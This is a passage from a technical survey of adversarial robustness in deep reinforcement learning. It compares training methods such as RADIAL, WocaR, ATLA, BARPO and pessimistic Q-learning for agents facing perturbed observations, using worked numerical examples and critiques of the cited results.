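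The adversarial loss is the PPO loss with worst-case action probabilities. RADIAL passes the whole range of permitted observations through the network, layer by layer, to get lower and upper bounds on each mean torque. The loss then uses the mean within those bounds that makes an action least likely if the action turned out better than expected, or most likely if it turned out worse.

For example, suppose the mean torque is 0.3 with σ = 0.2, the bounds on the mean are 0.1 and 0.5, and the agent drew a torque of 0.4. If that was a good action, the loss uses a mean of 0.1, which makes the action only 0.37 times as likely as under the original mean. If it was a bad action, the loss uses a mean of 0.4, which makes it 1.13 times as likely. Training raises the lowest probability the bounds allow for good actions and lowers the highest probability they allow for bad ones. Even at κ = 0, this encourages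 the policy to respond to its observations, unlike SA regularisation with a very large κ.

For deep Q-networks, which choose from a short list of actions, RADIAL computes a range of possible values for each action and penalises overlap between the ranges. It multiplies each overlap by the difference between the two actions' values, so an overlap between two almost equally good actions adds almost nothing to the penalty.

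### WocaR

SA regularisation and RADIAL treat each step separately. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) shows why this is a problem, using the example of an agent with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are safe without an attacker, but near the bomb a tiny change in one action can be fatal, so a smooth policy network gives little protection there and the agent needs to choose the other route.

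Their method, WocaR, trains a second critic, Q_wc, to estimate the return that follows an action if the strongest attacker is present from then on. Its training target is

r + γ × min over a in A(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and A(s′) is the set of actions that an attacker could provoke there. Bounds on the policy's outputs give a set that contains A(s′) but may be larger, so the estimate errs on the pessimistic side. The critic learns from data that the agent has already collected.

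The policy's loss has three parts:

loss = PPO loss − κ₁ × (average Q_wc of the policy's actions) + κ₂ × (weighted SA penalty)

Raising κ₁ gives worst-case value more influence relative to clean value. The last term is the SA penalty with more weight on states where the choice of action matters most. In Pong, these are moments when the ball is near the agent's paddle.

The published results may not reflect this objective well. Andam and colleagues report that the original code omits the state weights and computes A(s′) for an attack budget of 0.01 on every task. The usual test budgets are 5 to 15 times larger, so the critic estimated the damage from a much weaker attacker than the one used in testing.

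### ATLA and PA-ATLA

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a real attacker alongside the agent. It aims for

max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν)

where ν is the attacker's policy and J is the agent's return under that attack. ATLA holds the agent fixed while an SA-RL attacker learns, then holds the attacker fixed while the agent learns, and repeats. PA-ATLA, from Sun and colleagues, follows the same procedure with the PA-AD attacker.

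Clean return doesn't appear in this objective, which makes ATLA a form of maximin training. The designer has no weight to adjust and can only change the attack budget during training. A budget of zero gives ordinary PPO.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, note that alternating between training the agent and training the attacker doubles the number of training steps. It also needs fresh data, because the attacker must learn from the current agent's behaviour, which keeps changing. The agent may also overfit to the attacker it trains with. Liang and colleagues observed a PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d that had learned to jump on one leg, which they took as a possible sign of this.

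Nakanishi and colleagues removed the need to train the attacker separately. The attacker minimises the same return that the agent maximises, so the agent's critic, with its sign reversed, can serve both. They also added a penalty for departing from a reference distribution, such as random noise within the budget, which gave them an adjustable setting that ATLA lacked. A high penalty keeps the attacker close to the reference distribution, and lowering it lets the attacker concentrate on the most damaging observations.

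### Regret-based training

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that maximin training is too cautious because it often sacrifices clean return to improve the worst case. They also object to penalties, which make successful attacks rarer but don't prevent performance from collapsing when an attack succeeds.

Their evidence for the second point comes from a simulated highway on which all the agents scored about 22 without an attacker. An attacker made six attempts to change a RADIAL agent's action and succeeded 5% of the time, but the agent's score fell to 4.16. Against one of the regret-trained agents, 60% of attempts succeeded and the score was still 20.1. These figures are hard to interpret, because if the six attempts were per episode, the RADIAL agent lost about 18 points to an average of 0.3 successful attacks,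 which is about 60 points per success and nearly three times its clean score.

Belaire and colleagues define regret as a policy's value without an attacker minus the same policy's value with one. This is the robustness gap measured from a given observation, not the attacked regret defined earlier. Minimising the gap alone could produce an agent that ignores its observations, so for discrete actions they maximise

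clean value − β × regret

where β is a "caution weight". Ordinary training corresponds to β = 0.

Exact regret is hard to optimise, because it depends on every possible attacker's behaviour over the whole episode. They approximate it by adding up differences in immediate reward:

δ(ŝ) = R(ŝ, a) − min over s in B(ŝ) of R(s, a) + γ E[δ(ŝ′)]

Here ŝ is the agent's observation, a is the action it takes, and ŝ′ is the next observation. The first two terms compare the reward the agent expects with the lowest reward it could get if the true state were another state within the budget.

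For continuous actions, the method uses PPO with an advantage built from δ, with the sign reversed so that training favours low-regret actions. Another version trains the agent against a series of increasingly sophisticated attackers.

The approximation can miss delayed harm. On Hopper, an action that causes a fall ten steps later may earn nearly the same immediate reward as a good one, so δ may barely reflect the difference. Belaire and colleagues found a related weakness in the Q-learning version on Pong, where most actions earn the same immediate reward.

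### Adversarial counterfactual error

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) replaced the lowest nearby reward with an average. An agent under attack knows only that the true state is near its observation ŝ. It can hold a belief b, which assigns a probability to each candidate state. Adversarial counterfactual error is V(ŝ) − U(b), where V(ŝ) is the policy's value if the observation is true and there is no attacker, and U(b) is its value under attack given the belief.

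The version for training is

δ(ŝ) = R(ŝ, a) − R(b, a) + γ E[δ(ŝ′)]

where R(b, a) is the average reward for action a over the candidate states, weighted by b.

A theorem bounds the difference between δ and the true error by γKΞ/(1 − γ), where K is the largest clean value of any state and Ξ is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distribution without an attack and the next-observation distribution with one. This bound is too loose to help with the simulated robots. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K can be as high as 100, which makes the bound 9,900Ξ. In a deterministic simulator, even tiny attacks can bring Ξ close to its maximum of 1, so the bound can be near 9,900, although the error can't exceed 100. An appendix to the paper considers a different distance.

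The belief comes from asking which true states would have given an attacker a reason to show ŝ. In the better-performing of two versions, each candidate s gets the score

score(s) = D(π(·|ŝ), π(·|s)) / D(π(·|ν(s)), π(·|s))

where ν(s) is the most disruptive false observation that a 50-step search finds from s. The score is near 1 if ŝ would be about as disruptive as the best available attack, and near 0 if the attacker had a much better option. The belief is proportional to e^score(s).

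Suppose two candidate states have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so the belief gives them probabilities of 69% and 31%. The action would earn 3 if the observation were true, 1 in the first candidate state and 3 in the second. The weighted average reward across the candidates is about 1.6, so the one-step error is 1.4. The earlier regret formula would use the minimum reward across the candidates, 1, and give an error of 2.

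If the search finds the strongest attack, scores lie between 0 and 1, so one candidate can be at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as another. The observation itself always scores 0, because showing the true state changes nothing. Under this belief, the absence of an attack is therefore never more likely than any other candidate, so the objective needs another term to protect clean return.

During training, the method subtracts λδ from PPO's usual advantage. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary PPO. A very large λ favours actions that earn similar rewards in all nearby states, even if those rewards are low. Andam and colleagues report that the method needs two extra networks. They left it out of their comparison because it hadn't converged after 2 million training steps.

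### Advis

Adversarial importance sampling (Advis), which Andam and colleagues introduced in September 2026, combines RADIAL's worst-case probabilities with WocaR's emphasis on long-term return. It needs no extra network or data. Importance sampling estimates one policy's return from episodes that another policy collected. If the first policy is half as likely as the second to take the actions recorded in an episode, that episode counts half as much.

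Let π^wc(a|s) be RADIAL's worst-case probability of an action, and π_old the policy that collected the data. The importance weight up to step t is

ρₜ = ∏ₖ₌₀ᵗ π^wc(aₖ|sₖ) / π_old(aₖ|sₖ)

and the estimated worst-case return from N episodes of length T is

Ĵ_wc = (1/N) Σᵢ ρ_{T−1}(τᵢ) R(τᵢ)

where R(τᵢ) is the return of episode τᵢ. In the earlier torque example, a good action multiplies the weight by 0.37 and a bad one by 1.13. Episodes full of good actions therefore count for much less.

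The weights can quickly become extreme. Ten good actions like the one in the example shrink an episode's weight to 0.00005. To limit this, Andam and colleagues raise the attack budget gradually from zero to its full value over the first 75% of training. They also compute weights over short windows, cap them in some versions, and try estimators that divide by the sum of the weights. These normalised estimators generally gave more robust agents, and the most stable one weighted each reward using only the weights up to that step.

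Ĵ_wc is a useful training signal but not a true worst-case return, because RADIAL chooses a different worst-case mean for each sampled action. The probabilities in π^wc therefore needn't add up to 1 and may not describe any policy that a real attacker could produce.

Advis adds β times one of three losses to the PPO loss, where J is the clean return:

- The worst-case loss is −Ĵ_wc.
- The squared loss is (J − Ĵ_wc)².
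- The ReLU loss is max(0, J − Ĵ_wc), which ignores cases where the worst-case estimate is higher than the clean return.

All three losses allow clean return to fall if that raises worst-case return enough. The squared and ReLU losses can also improve when clean return falls and worst-case return stays the same, because the gap between the two narrows. The worst-case loss does not improve in this case.

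The difference matters when β is large. If the PPO loss is simply −J, the ReLU version prefers the policy with the highest J − β(J − Ĵ_wc). For the three policies in the earlier table, the scores are:

| β | A (3,000 clean, 500 worst-case) | B (2,400, 1,500) | C (900, 850) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,250 | 2,130 | 885 |
| 1 | 500 | 1,500 | 850 |
| 2 | −2,000 | 600 | 800 |

At β = 2, C scores highest under the objective, although B has better clean and attacked returns. The score equals (1 − β)J + βĴ_wc, so above β = 1 a higher clean return lowers it. Under the worst-case loss, which scores policies by J + βĴ_wc, A scores highest below β = 0.6 and B above it, and C never does. Andam and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 1.5. In real training the threshold won't be exactly 1, because PPO's loss is on a different scale from the return.

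If the code treats J as a fixed number computed from the collected episodes, gradient descent can't reduce the loss by lowering J, so the ReLU loss pushes the policy in the same direction as the worst-case loss until the gap closes.

None of the three losses was consistently best across the tasks, so the loss is another setting to tune. The selection procedure also affects the balance. Andam and colleagues first discarded agents with poor clean returns, then chose the most robust of the rest. A stricter cutoff on clean return could have led them to a different β and a policy with higher clean return but lower worst-case return.

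## Why training against the strongest attacker lowers clean return

Maximin training takes no account of clean return, but it need not lower it. When no false observation changes the best action, the same policy is best on both returns, and maximin training ought to find it. Li and colleagues tested this in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, published at ICLR 2026. They trained agents on the four simulated robots with the ordinary PPO loss and with a maximin version of it:

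| Task | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, worst-case | Maximin, clean | Maximin, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Maximin training raised worst-case return on every task, but it cut clean return by 32% (Hopper) to 72% (HalfCheetah). The six attacks barely lowered the Ant agent's return, with a gap of 61 points between clean and attacked return, but without an attack it earned less than a third as much as the ordinary agent. Each figure comes from one agent, the median of 17 that Li and colleagues trained.

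One explanation is that training with and without the attacker could reach the same excellent policy, but gradient training usually stops before it gets there, and the attacker changes which policy it stops at.

### Stationary points

Gradient training adjusts a policy's parameters θ in small steps, each in the direction that raises the objective fastest, and settles where the gradient is zero. Li and colleagues call a policy first-order stationary if the gradient is zero at its parameters and the objective does not curve upward in any direction. Every local maximum satisfies this definition, even if the objective is much higher at the global maximum.

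Ordinary training climbs the clean return J(θ). Maximin training climbs the worst-case return, which is

J(θ) − G(θ)

where G(θ) is the policy's robustness gap. Subtracting G can leave the highest peak in place and still create new, lower peaks elsewhere.

Li and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, maximin training approaches a stationary policy. Over K updates,

average squared gradient ≤ 4σ√(ΔL/K) + 2M²δ/μ

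Here σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates, Δ is the gap between the initial policy's worst-case return and the best possible worst-case return, and L and M describe how smooth the problem is. μ measures the curvature of the attacker's problem, and δ measures how far the training attacker falls short of the strongest one. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the first term, but no amount of training removes the second.

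Ordinary policy-gradient training approaches a stationary policy at the same rate as maximin training, so the theorem is no reason to expect maximin training to end with a lower return. That part of the explanation depends on the shape of the objective.

### How the attacker cuts valleys into the objective

Consider five invented policies in a row, where training can move only between neighbours:

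| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean return | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,900 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Robustness gap | 50 | 900 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Worst-case return | 950 | 500 | 400 | 1,300 | 2,600 |

Policy 5 has the highest clean return and the highest worst-case return. Ordinary training reaches it from any starting point, because clean return rises at every step towards it. Maximin training reaches it only from policies 3 and 4. From policy 2, maximin training moves to policy 1 and stops there, because policy 1's only neighbour has a lower worst-case return. Policy 1's worst-case return is little more than a third of policy 5's, although policy 1 looks very robust because it has the smallest gap between clean and worst-case return.

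The valley appears because the policies in the middle are fragile. Something similar may happen when a robot learns to walk. An agent that hardly reacts to its observations gives an attacker little to exploit, but it has to react to those observations to earn a higher return. If its early reactions are crude, false readings can do a lot of harm, and worst-case return falls before it rises.

Ordinary training does not account for the gap between clean and attacked return, so when several policies have similar clean returns, it is as likely to produce a fragile one as a robust one. Li and colleagues go further, arguing that its updates tend to make policies more fragile.

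### A trap in a two-state task

Li and colleagues constructed a small task in which maximin training has such a trap. The task has a bad state and a good state, and two actions, here called effort and idling. In the bad state, effort gives a reward of −0.45 and leads to the good state with probability 0.3, while idling gives −0.1 and leads there with probability 0.01. In the good state, both actions give a reward of 0.5, but the agent stays there with probability 0.8 with effort and 0.01 with idling. The discount factor is 0.9, the agent is equally likely to start in either state, and the attacker can make either state look like the other.

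Effort is the best action in both states. An agent that always makes an effort is worth 1.03 with or without an attacker, because it ignores its observations. An agent that always idles is equally immune but is worth only −0.65. Suppose training starts from the idle agent and tries making an effort 10% of the time:

| Where the agent adds 10% effort | Clean value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
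| Nowhere | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Good state only | −0.62 | −0.82 |
| Bad state only | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Both states | −0.78 | −0.78 |

Without an attacker, making an effort more often in the good state raises return, so ordinary training increases effort there. Once the agent makes an effort in that state more than about 78% of the time, effort in the bad state also raises return, and training continues to the best policy.

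The attacker blocks this route by swapping the two states. An agent that makes an effort only when it sees the good state then loses reward for effort in the bad state, and afterwards loses its position in the good one by staying idle. Every small change to the idle policy lowers its worst-case value, so the policy is stationary. Any gradual path from there to the best policy must pass through worst-case values of about −0.94 or lower.

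Li and colleagues found that training leads about a third of starting policies to the idle policy. They also showed that the policies with no robustness gap form two regions that touch at a single point, where the agent makes an effort about 78% of the time in both states. Training that stays within these regions would have to pass through that point to reach the best policy in them.

The proofs show that a task like this exists, but not that such traps are common in larger tasks. The example also doesn't explain why ordinary training produces fragile agents, because here ordinary training finds a policy that is both optimal and fully robust.

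### BARPO

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is a less hostile training attacker. At each recorded step, their maximin loss searches for the false observation ŝ that, as in RADIAL, makes a good action least likely or a bad one most likely. In bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation (BARPO), the search instead looks for the ŝ that changes the distribution over actions the most, whether or not the change does harm. The full loss is

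loss = PPO loss at the true observation + κ × PPO loss at ŝ

apart from an entropy term. The first part is the standard-training term. SA regularisation runs the same search, but it penalises the change in the distribution itself. BARPO trains the policy to choose good actions when it sees ŝ.

Suppose false observations in the earlier torque example can move the mean from 0.3 to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. The maximin attacker picks 0.1, which makes the good action, 0.4, only 0.37 times as likely as it was at 0.3. BARPO's attacker could pick either 0.1 or 0.5, because they are equally large changes, and at 0.5 the good action is as likely as it was at 0.3. If it picks each half the time, the good action is on average 0.68 times as likely.

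Li and colleagues tested each change separately. The table gives clean return, then worst-case return:

| Task | Maximin attacker with standard term | BARPO attacker without standard term | Full BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,997 / 1,086 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
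| Ant | 5,390 / 1,185 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Changing only the attacker gave higher clean and worst-case returns than plain maximin training on all four tasks, although the gain in worst-case return on Hopper was just 36 points. The maximin agents were therefore far from the best achievable trade-off between clean and worst-case return, and most of the clean return they lost did not make them more robust.

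Adding the standard term to maximin training restored most or all of the lost clean return. On Walker2d it also nearly doubled the worst-case return, even though the term does not account for attacks. This fits the idea that the term helps training escape poor policies. On Ant, however, adding the term lowered the worst-case return from 1,648 to 1,185.

On Walker2d, adding the term to BARPO raised clean return by 445 points but lowered worst-case return by 774. On HalfCheetah, it raised clean return by 1,218 points and lowered worst-case return by 156. Both returns rose on Hopper and Ant.

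The weight κ moves the balance in the same way. On HalfCheetah, κ = 0.1 gave a clean return of 5,133 and a worst-case return of 749. Raising κ to 0.3 lowered clean return by 296 points and raised worst-case return by 2,432. Raising it again to 1 lowered clean return by another 994 points and raised worst-case return by only 255. Better training removes much of the apparent loss of clean return from robustness, but the two returns still conflict somewhat among the policies BARPO finds.

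How the agent uses the false observation also matters. On Walker2d, SA regularisation reached a clean return of 4,875 but a worst-case return of 997. BARPO's worst-case return was 2,699, and it had the highest worst-case return on every task in a comparison with SA regularisation, RADIAL and WocaR. That comparison left out CAR-PPO, whose published scores, given earlier, are higher than BARPO's on both returns in all four tasks.

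Maximin training failed most clearly on Humanoid, a two-legged robot with 348 observations and 17 torques. The maximin agent had a clean return of 551, compared with 5,227 for ordinary PPO. Its lowest return under four attacks was also worse, at 522 compared with PPO's 910. BARPO had a clean return of 6,615 and a lowest attacked return of 6,031, but Li and colleagues did not run SA-RL or PA-AD on this task, and those attacks would probably have lowered the attacked returns.

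### A bad landscape or too strong an attacker?

Maximin training performed badly on its own objective, since other agents had higher worst-case returns. The results do not establish that valleys were the reason, because replacing the attacker changes both the shape of the objective and the strength of the attack. A simpler possible explanation is that the maximin attacker is so strong that the agent learns little from its good actions.

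The attacker in the experiments also differs from the one in the theory. It chooses ŝ after the agent has drawn an action, which gives it an advantage over any real attacker, who must choose first. But it is weaker in another way, because the training data come from runs without attacks, so the loss leaves out the states an attack would drive the robot into. The resulting loss is closer to RADIAL's adversarial loss than to the worst-case return J(θ) − G(θ).

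Andam and colleagues used ATLA to train agents against an attacker that really plans ahead. These agents had clean returns of 5,401 on HalfCheetah and 6,132 on Walker2d, but worst-case returns of only 343 and 222. They kept their clean return and gained little robustness, the opposite of what happened to Li's maximin agents. RADIAL was more like Li's agents on Walker2d, with a clean return of 3,114 and a worst-case return of 543. Low clean return may therefore come more from this particular loss than from maximin training in general. The evidence is not decisive, because Andam and colleagues' cutoff on clean return may have removed the ATLA agents that fell into traps.

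CAR-PPO is another reason for doubt, because it kept most or all of its clean return despite searching for the worst error near each observation.

Some fairly cheap experiments could separate the explanations:

- Start maximin training from a finished BARPO policy. If the policy stays good, a good stationary point exists and training from scratch fails to reach it. If the policy deteriorates, the loss itself is at fault.
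- Compare all 17 maximin runs. In the two-state task, most starting policies escape the trap, so traps of that kind should produce a mixture of good and bad agents. An attacker that is simply too strong should make nearly all of them bad.
- Measure worst-case return along a path between a maximin policy and a BARPO policy, to see whether there is a valley.

Li and colleagues report none of these. The landscapes they draw for the robots are illustrations.

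### What the theorems assume

The convergence theorem requires the objective to be smooth and the attacker's problem to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point that shifts gradually as the policy changes. Li and colleagues accept that deep networks may not meet these conditions.

The convexity condition fails for the kind of policy they trained. Suppose the agent draws exactly its mean torque and the estimated return is positive. The function that must be strongly convex is then a positive number times the log-probability of that torque given the observation. This function peaks when the observation is accurate, but a strongly convex function cannot have a peak inside its domain. The condition also fails in the two-state task that illustrates the trap, because the strongest attack changes abruptly as the agent's effort in one state overtakes its effort in the other,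 so the theorem does not cover that task.

Another theorem is meant to justify BARPO's attacker. It considers an attacker that takes K gradient steps to lower the agent's value, and proves that the value lost is at least

2δ/(λK) × D

plus smaller terms. D is the resulting divergence between the action distributions, λ measures how sharply the action probabilities respond to the observation, and δ is now a margin in the attacker's step size. So an attack that sets out to lower value, and changes the actions a lot, does real damage. BARPO needs the converse, that an attack chosen only to change the actions also does damage, and the theorem does not establish this.

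A further theorem relates robustness to how flat the objective is around a maximin stationary point, and Li and colleagues connect this flatness with better generalisation. The theorem requires steps so large that, without noise, gradient training would never get closer to the stationary point in any direction, so it is hard to apply to agents whose training has converged.

### Keeping the task solvable

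Several methods try to stop the attacker from overwhelming the agent during training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) starts with a random attacker and strengthens it as the agent improves. The attacker applies disturbing forces instead of changing observations, but the training problem is similar. The attacker chooses each disturbance with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), where J is the agent's resulting return and τ is a temperature. If two disturbances would give the agent returns of 10 and 20, the attacker picks the more harmful one 52% of the time at τ = 100, 73% at τ = 10 and almost always at τ = 1.

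Reddi and colleagues gradually lowered τ towards zero, so the agent eventually faced the strongest attacker. They reported that this gave better performance and robustness than training at full strength from the start. Li and colleagues also strengthened the attack gradually, raising its budget from zero over the first 75% of training, but their maximin agents still lost much of their clean return.

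Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) adjust the attack's strength from state to state in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent crosses a narrow bridge. On open ground the agent can recover from badly distorted observations, but on the bridge the same distortion may make a fall unavoidable. If the bridge is the only route, no amount of training helps, and the agent loses the reward signal it needs to learn.

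Their rule limits each attack so that a well-adapted agent could still achieve a return of at least

Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst)

where Q_clean is the best achievable return without an attack and Q_worst is the best achievable under the strongest one. If these are 100 and 20 and α = 0.6, the attack must leave a return of 68 within reach. A higher α means weaker attacks. The rule also affects which risks are worth taking. With α = 0.6, the agent should choose a safer route if it gains more than about 1.5 points of worst-case return for each point of clean return it gives up.

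In practice, nobody knows the best achievable returns, so Schott and colleagues instead use the returns of a slowly updated copy of the current agent. A critic predicts the copy's return for 40 attack sizes, and the method finds the largest size at which the predicted return meets the threshold. It then draws the actual attack size at random, with 99% of draws below this limit and an average of about a fifth of it.

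Their diagnosis differs from the landscape account. In the bridge example, no good policy exists under the strongest attack, whereas in the two-state task one exists but training misses it. The BARPO results support the second diagnosis for HalfCheetah at the usual budget. One agent achieved a worst-case return of 3,181, so the task was still solvable under the attacks tried, and the lack of a good policy does not explain why the maximin agent reached only 1,079.

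Schott and colleagues tested their method only on HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. They trained an agent for 20 million steps without attacks, then for another 30 million with attacks. Agents trained at one fixed attack size did well at that size but poorly at much smaller or larger ones. Drawing the size uniformly at random gave broader protection. In the main comparison, the reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 did better still, both with and without an attack. In further tests, specialised agents slightly beat it at some sizes.

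All the test attacks were random or used a single gradient step, and none planned ahead, so the worst-case return of these agents is unknown. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from adapting to the state. The method draws many small attacks and a few very large ones, up to 0.5, while the uniform method spreads its draws evenly. Training an agent on the same mix of sizes, assigned without regard to the state, would separate the effect of the mix from the effect of adapting to the state.

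## Caution and adaptation at decision time

Clean return depends on how an agent chooses actions as well as on what it learned in training. Two agents with the same learned values can earn very different returns if one treats its observations as accurate and the other allows for an attacker.

### The pessimistic rule

A Q-learning agent normally acts greedily, which means that it picks the action with the highest learned value in the state it observes. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, proposed a more cautious rule, which has four steps:

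1. The agent keeps a list of the true states it could be in. When it receives an observation ŝ, it removes every state that the attacker could not have disguised as ŝ.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest learned value over the remaining candidates.
3. It takes the action whose lowest value is highest.
4. It replaces each candidate with the states that the action could have led to, and waits for the next observation.

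If M is the set of remaining candidates, the chosen action is

argmaxₐ min over m in M of Q(m,a)

In the earlier two-state task, the agent plays safe for a reward of 0.4 if X and Y are both candidates, and matches the state if only one is left. With an attack budget between 0.5 and 1, no other policy can beat this one on either clean or attacked return. With a budget of 1 or more, both states always remain candidates, so the agent earns only 0.4 even when nobody attacks.

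The rule does not reduce clean return when the learned values are accurate and one action is best in every candidate state, because that action also has the highest worst-case value across those states. It can reduce clean return when the best action differs between candidate states.

Sun and Zheng also used the rule in training, computing each learning target as if the agent would act pessimistically from then on. They proved that, in a finite task with smooth rewards and transitions, the gap between the best clean value and the value under attack is eventually at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² times a quantity proportional to the attack budget. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 19,900, so the bound is very loose.

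In an experiment on a continuous maze, the pessimistic agent scored 163 without an attacker, compared with 157 for an ordinary deep Q-network. Under the PA-AD attack with the larger of two budgets, it scored 177 and the ordinary network scored −36. The agent needed to remember past observations to perform well under attack. Under a gradient-based attack, the full method scored 176, but a version without this memory, which considered every state near the current observation, scored −71.

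### The decision rule and the learned values

The pessimistic method changes both training and action choice, so its results don't show which change matters. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng separated the two changes. Their PB-GT method collects training data with the pessimistic rule while under attack, but learns ordinary values from that data. They tested both the pessimistic values and the PB-GT values, each with greedy and with pessimistic play.

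The main test was a 5×5 grid. Each step costs 1 point, reaching the gold earns 10 and hitting the bomb loses 10. An episode ends after 1,000 steps if the agent has reached neither. The attacker can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. Venkatesh and colleagues trained 500 agents of each kind and tested each one under 22 conditions, consisting of 21 trained attackers and no attacker. The last column averages each agent's lowest score:

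| Learned values | Play | Clean, mean | Clean, median | Worst of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Greedy | 7.35 | 7.38 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic | −687 | −788 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | 7.09 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7.45 | 7.44 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Pessimistic | −732 | −828 | −848 |

Pessimistic play provided most of the protection and caused nearly all of the loss in clean score. Switching from greedy to pessimistic play raised the worst score of 90% of the agents with pessimistic values and 76% of those with PB-GT values. Pessimistic training added a smaller gain, from −848 to −744. With greedy play, a typical agent with pessimistic values still reached the gold, and the median clean score was 7.09. The mean was lower because a few agents did very badly.

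The agent loses clean return because it can't rule out enough states. Even without an attacker, an average of 3.6 candidate states remained at each step, often including cells next to the bomb. The agent was so cautious that about 70% of its clean episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit.

Accurate observations do little to narrow down which cells the agent might be in. Suppose the agent is in cell 3 of a long row and the attacker can shift the reading by one. An accurate reading of 3 leaves cells 2, 3 and 4 as candidates. After a step to the right, the candidates are 3, 4 and 5, and an accurate reading of 4 rules out none of them. A false reading of 5 would have ruled out cell 3. In the experiment, the average number of candidates fell from 3.6 to 2.5 under attack.

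This is a problem for Venkatesh and colleagues' suggested remedy of acting pessimistically only when many candidates remain or the best greedy actions have similar values. On this grid, using the number of candidates alone would make the agent more cautious when nobody is attacking.

The full pessimistic method's clean return was 695 points lower than standard Q-learning's, and its worst-case return was 225 points higher. It therefore has a higher average return only if a strong attacker is present in more than about three-quarters of episodes.

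This trade-off isn't inherent to the task. An agent that ignored its observations and moved at random would reach the gold or the bomb in at most about 35 steps on average from any starting cell. It would average no worse than about −45 with or without an attacker, so it would dominate the pessimistic agent. The huge losses in the table come from agents that get stuck, and an occasional random move would probably free them.

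### Where caution costs less

On a continuous version of the grid, the pessimistic agent scored 3.67 without an attacker and standard Q-learning scored 4.08, a difference well within the variation between the ten training runs. Under an attacker that searched 32 false observations at each step for the most harmful one, the pessimistic agent scored 1.98 and the standard agent scored −20.75. The attack budget was half the length of one move, compared with a whole move on the 5×5 grid. Venkatesh and colleagues think the larger budget explains the large loss of clean return on the 5×5 grid, but they have not tested this on a larger grid.

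In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the pessimistic and standard agents both earned the maximum clean return of 500. Under a similar search attack, the pessimistic agent averaged 459 and the standard agent 300. Pessimistic play also worked here without special training. When Venkatesh and colleagues applied it to the standard agent's network, the return stayed at 500 with no attacker, under random noise and under the search attack. But when they attacked only the pole's sensors, raising the attack budget from 0.05 to 0.10 cut this version's return from 500 to 140 in a test with two networks.

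Pessimistic play also needs more computation. Each decision took 6.8 times as long as a greedy one on the 5×5 grid, 2.3 times as long on the continuous grid and 34 times as long in CartPole. The CartPole agent checked 16 candidate states, covering every combination of two values for each of its four observations. The same scheme would need 2,048 candidates for Hopper's 11 observations and 2¹¹¹ for the older version of Ant. To update their candidates, the continuous-grid and CartPole agents also used the exact equations of motion, which a real robot wouldn't have.

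An attacker that knows what is on the candidate list can exploit it. On the 5×5 grid, the pessimistic agent averaged −159 against three attackers trained to beat its rule without seeing the list, and −435 against three that could see it.

### Choosing among several policies

A pessimistic agent is cautious in every episode because it never learns whether an attacker is present. An agent that plays many episodes can get some evidence of this from its returns. The agent in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) prepares several policies in training and uses this evidence to choose among them at test time.

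They measure success over T episodes by

Regret(T) = max over π of Σₜ [J(π, νₜ) − J(πₜ, νₜ)]

Here πₜ is the policy the agent uses in episode t, νₜ is the attacker's policy in that episode, and J is the resulting return. This regret compares the agent's return with that of the single policy that would have done best against the attackers that appeared. It differs from attacked regret, which always assumes the strongest attacker, and from the regret that Belaire and colleagues minimise in training.

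For example, policy A in the earlier invented table earns 3,000 in a clean episode and 500 in the worst case, while policy B earns 2,400 and 1,500. If the strongest attacker appears in 30 of 100 episodes, A earns 225,000 in total and B earns 213,000, so an agent that always plays B has a regret of 12,000. B is the better choice if the attacker appears in more than 37.5% of episodes.

Liu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee low regret against every attacker if regret is measured relative to all possible policies. For any α below 1, no algorithm can guarantee regret below T^α times a polynomial in the size of the task.

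The proof uses a task like a combination lock. The agent must choose correctly between two actions at each of H steps, and one mistake loses the only reward, which comes at the end. The attacker shows the same meaningless observation at every step, so the agent can't tell when it has made a mistake. It must search 2^H sequences, about a million when H = 20. The paper's printed example makes the same action correct at every step, but the argument works only if the correct action varies. Liu and colleagues note that the result may not apply when the attacker can make only small changes and the task is smooth.

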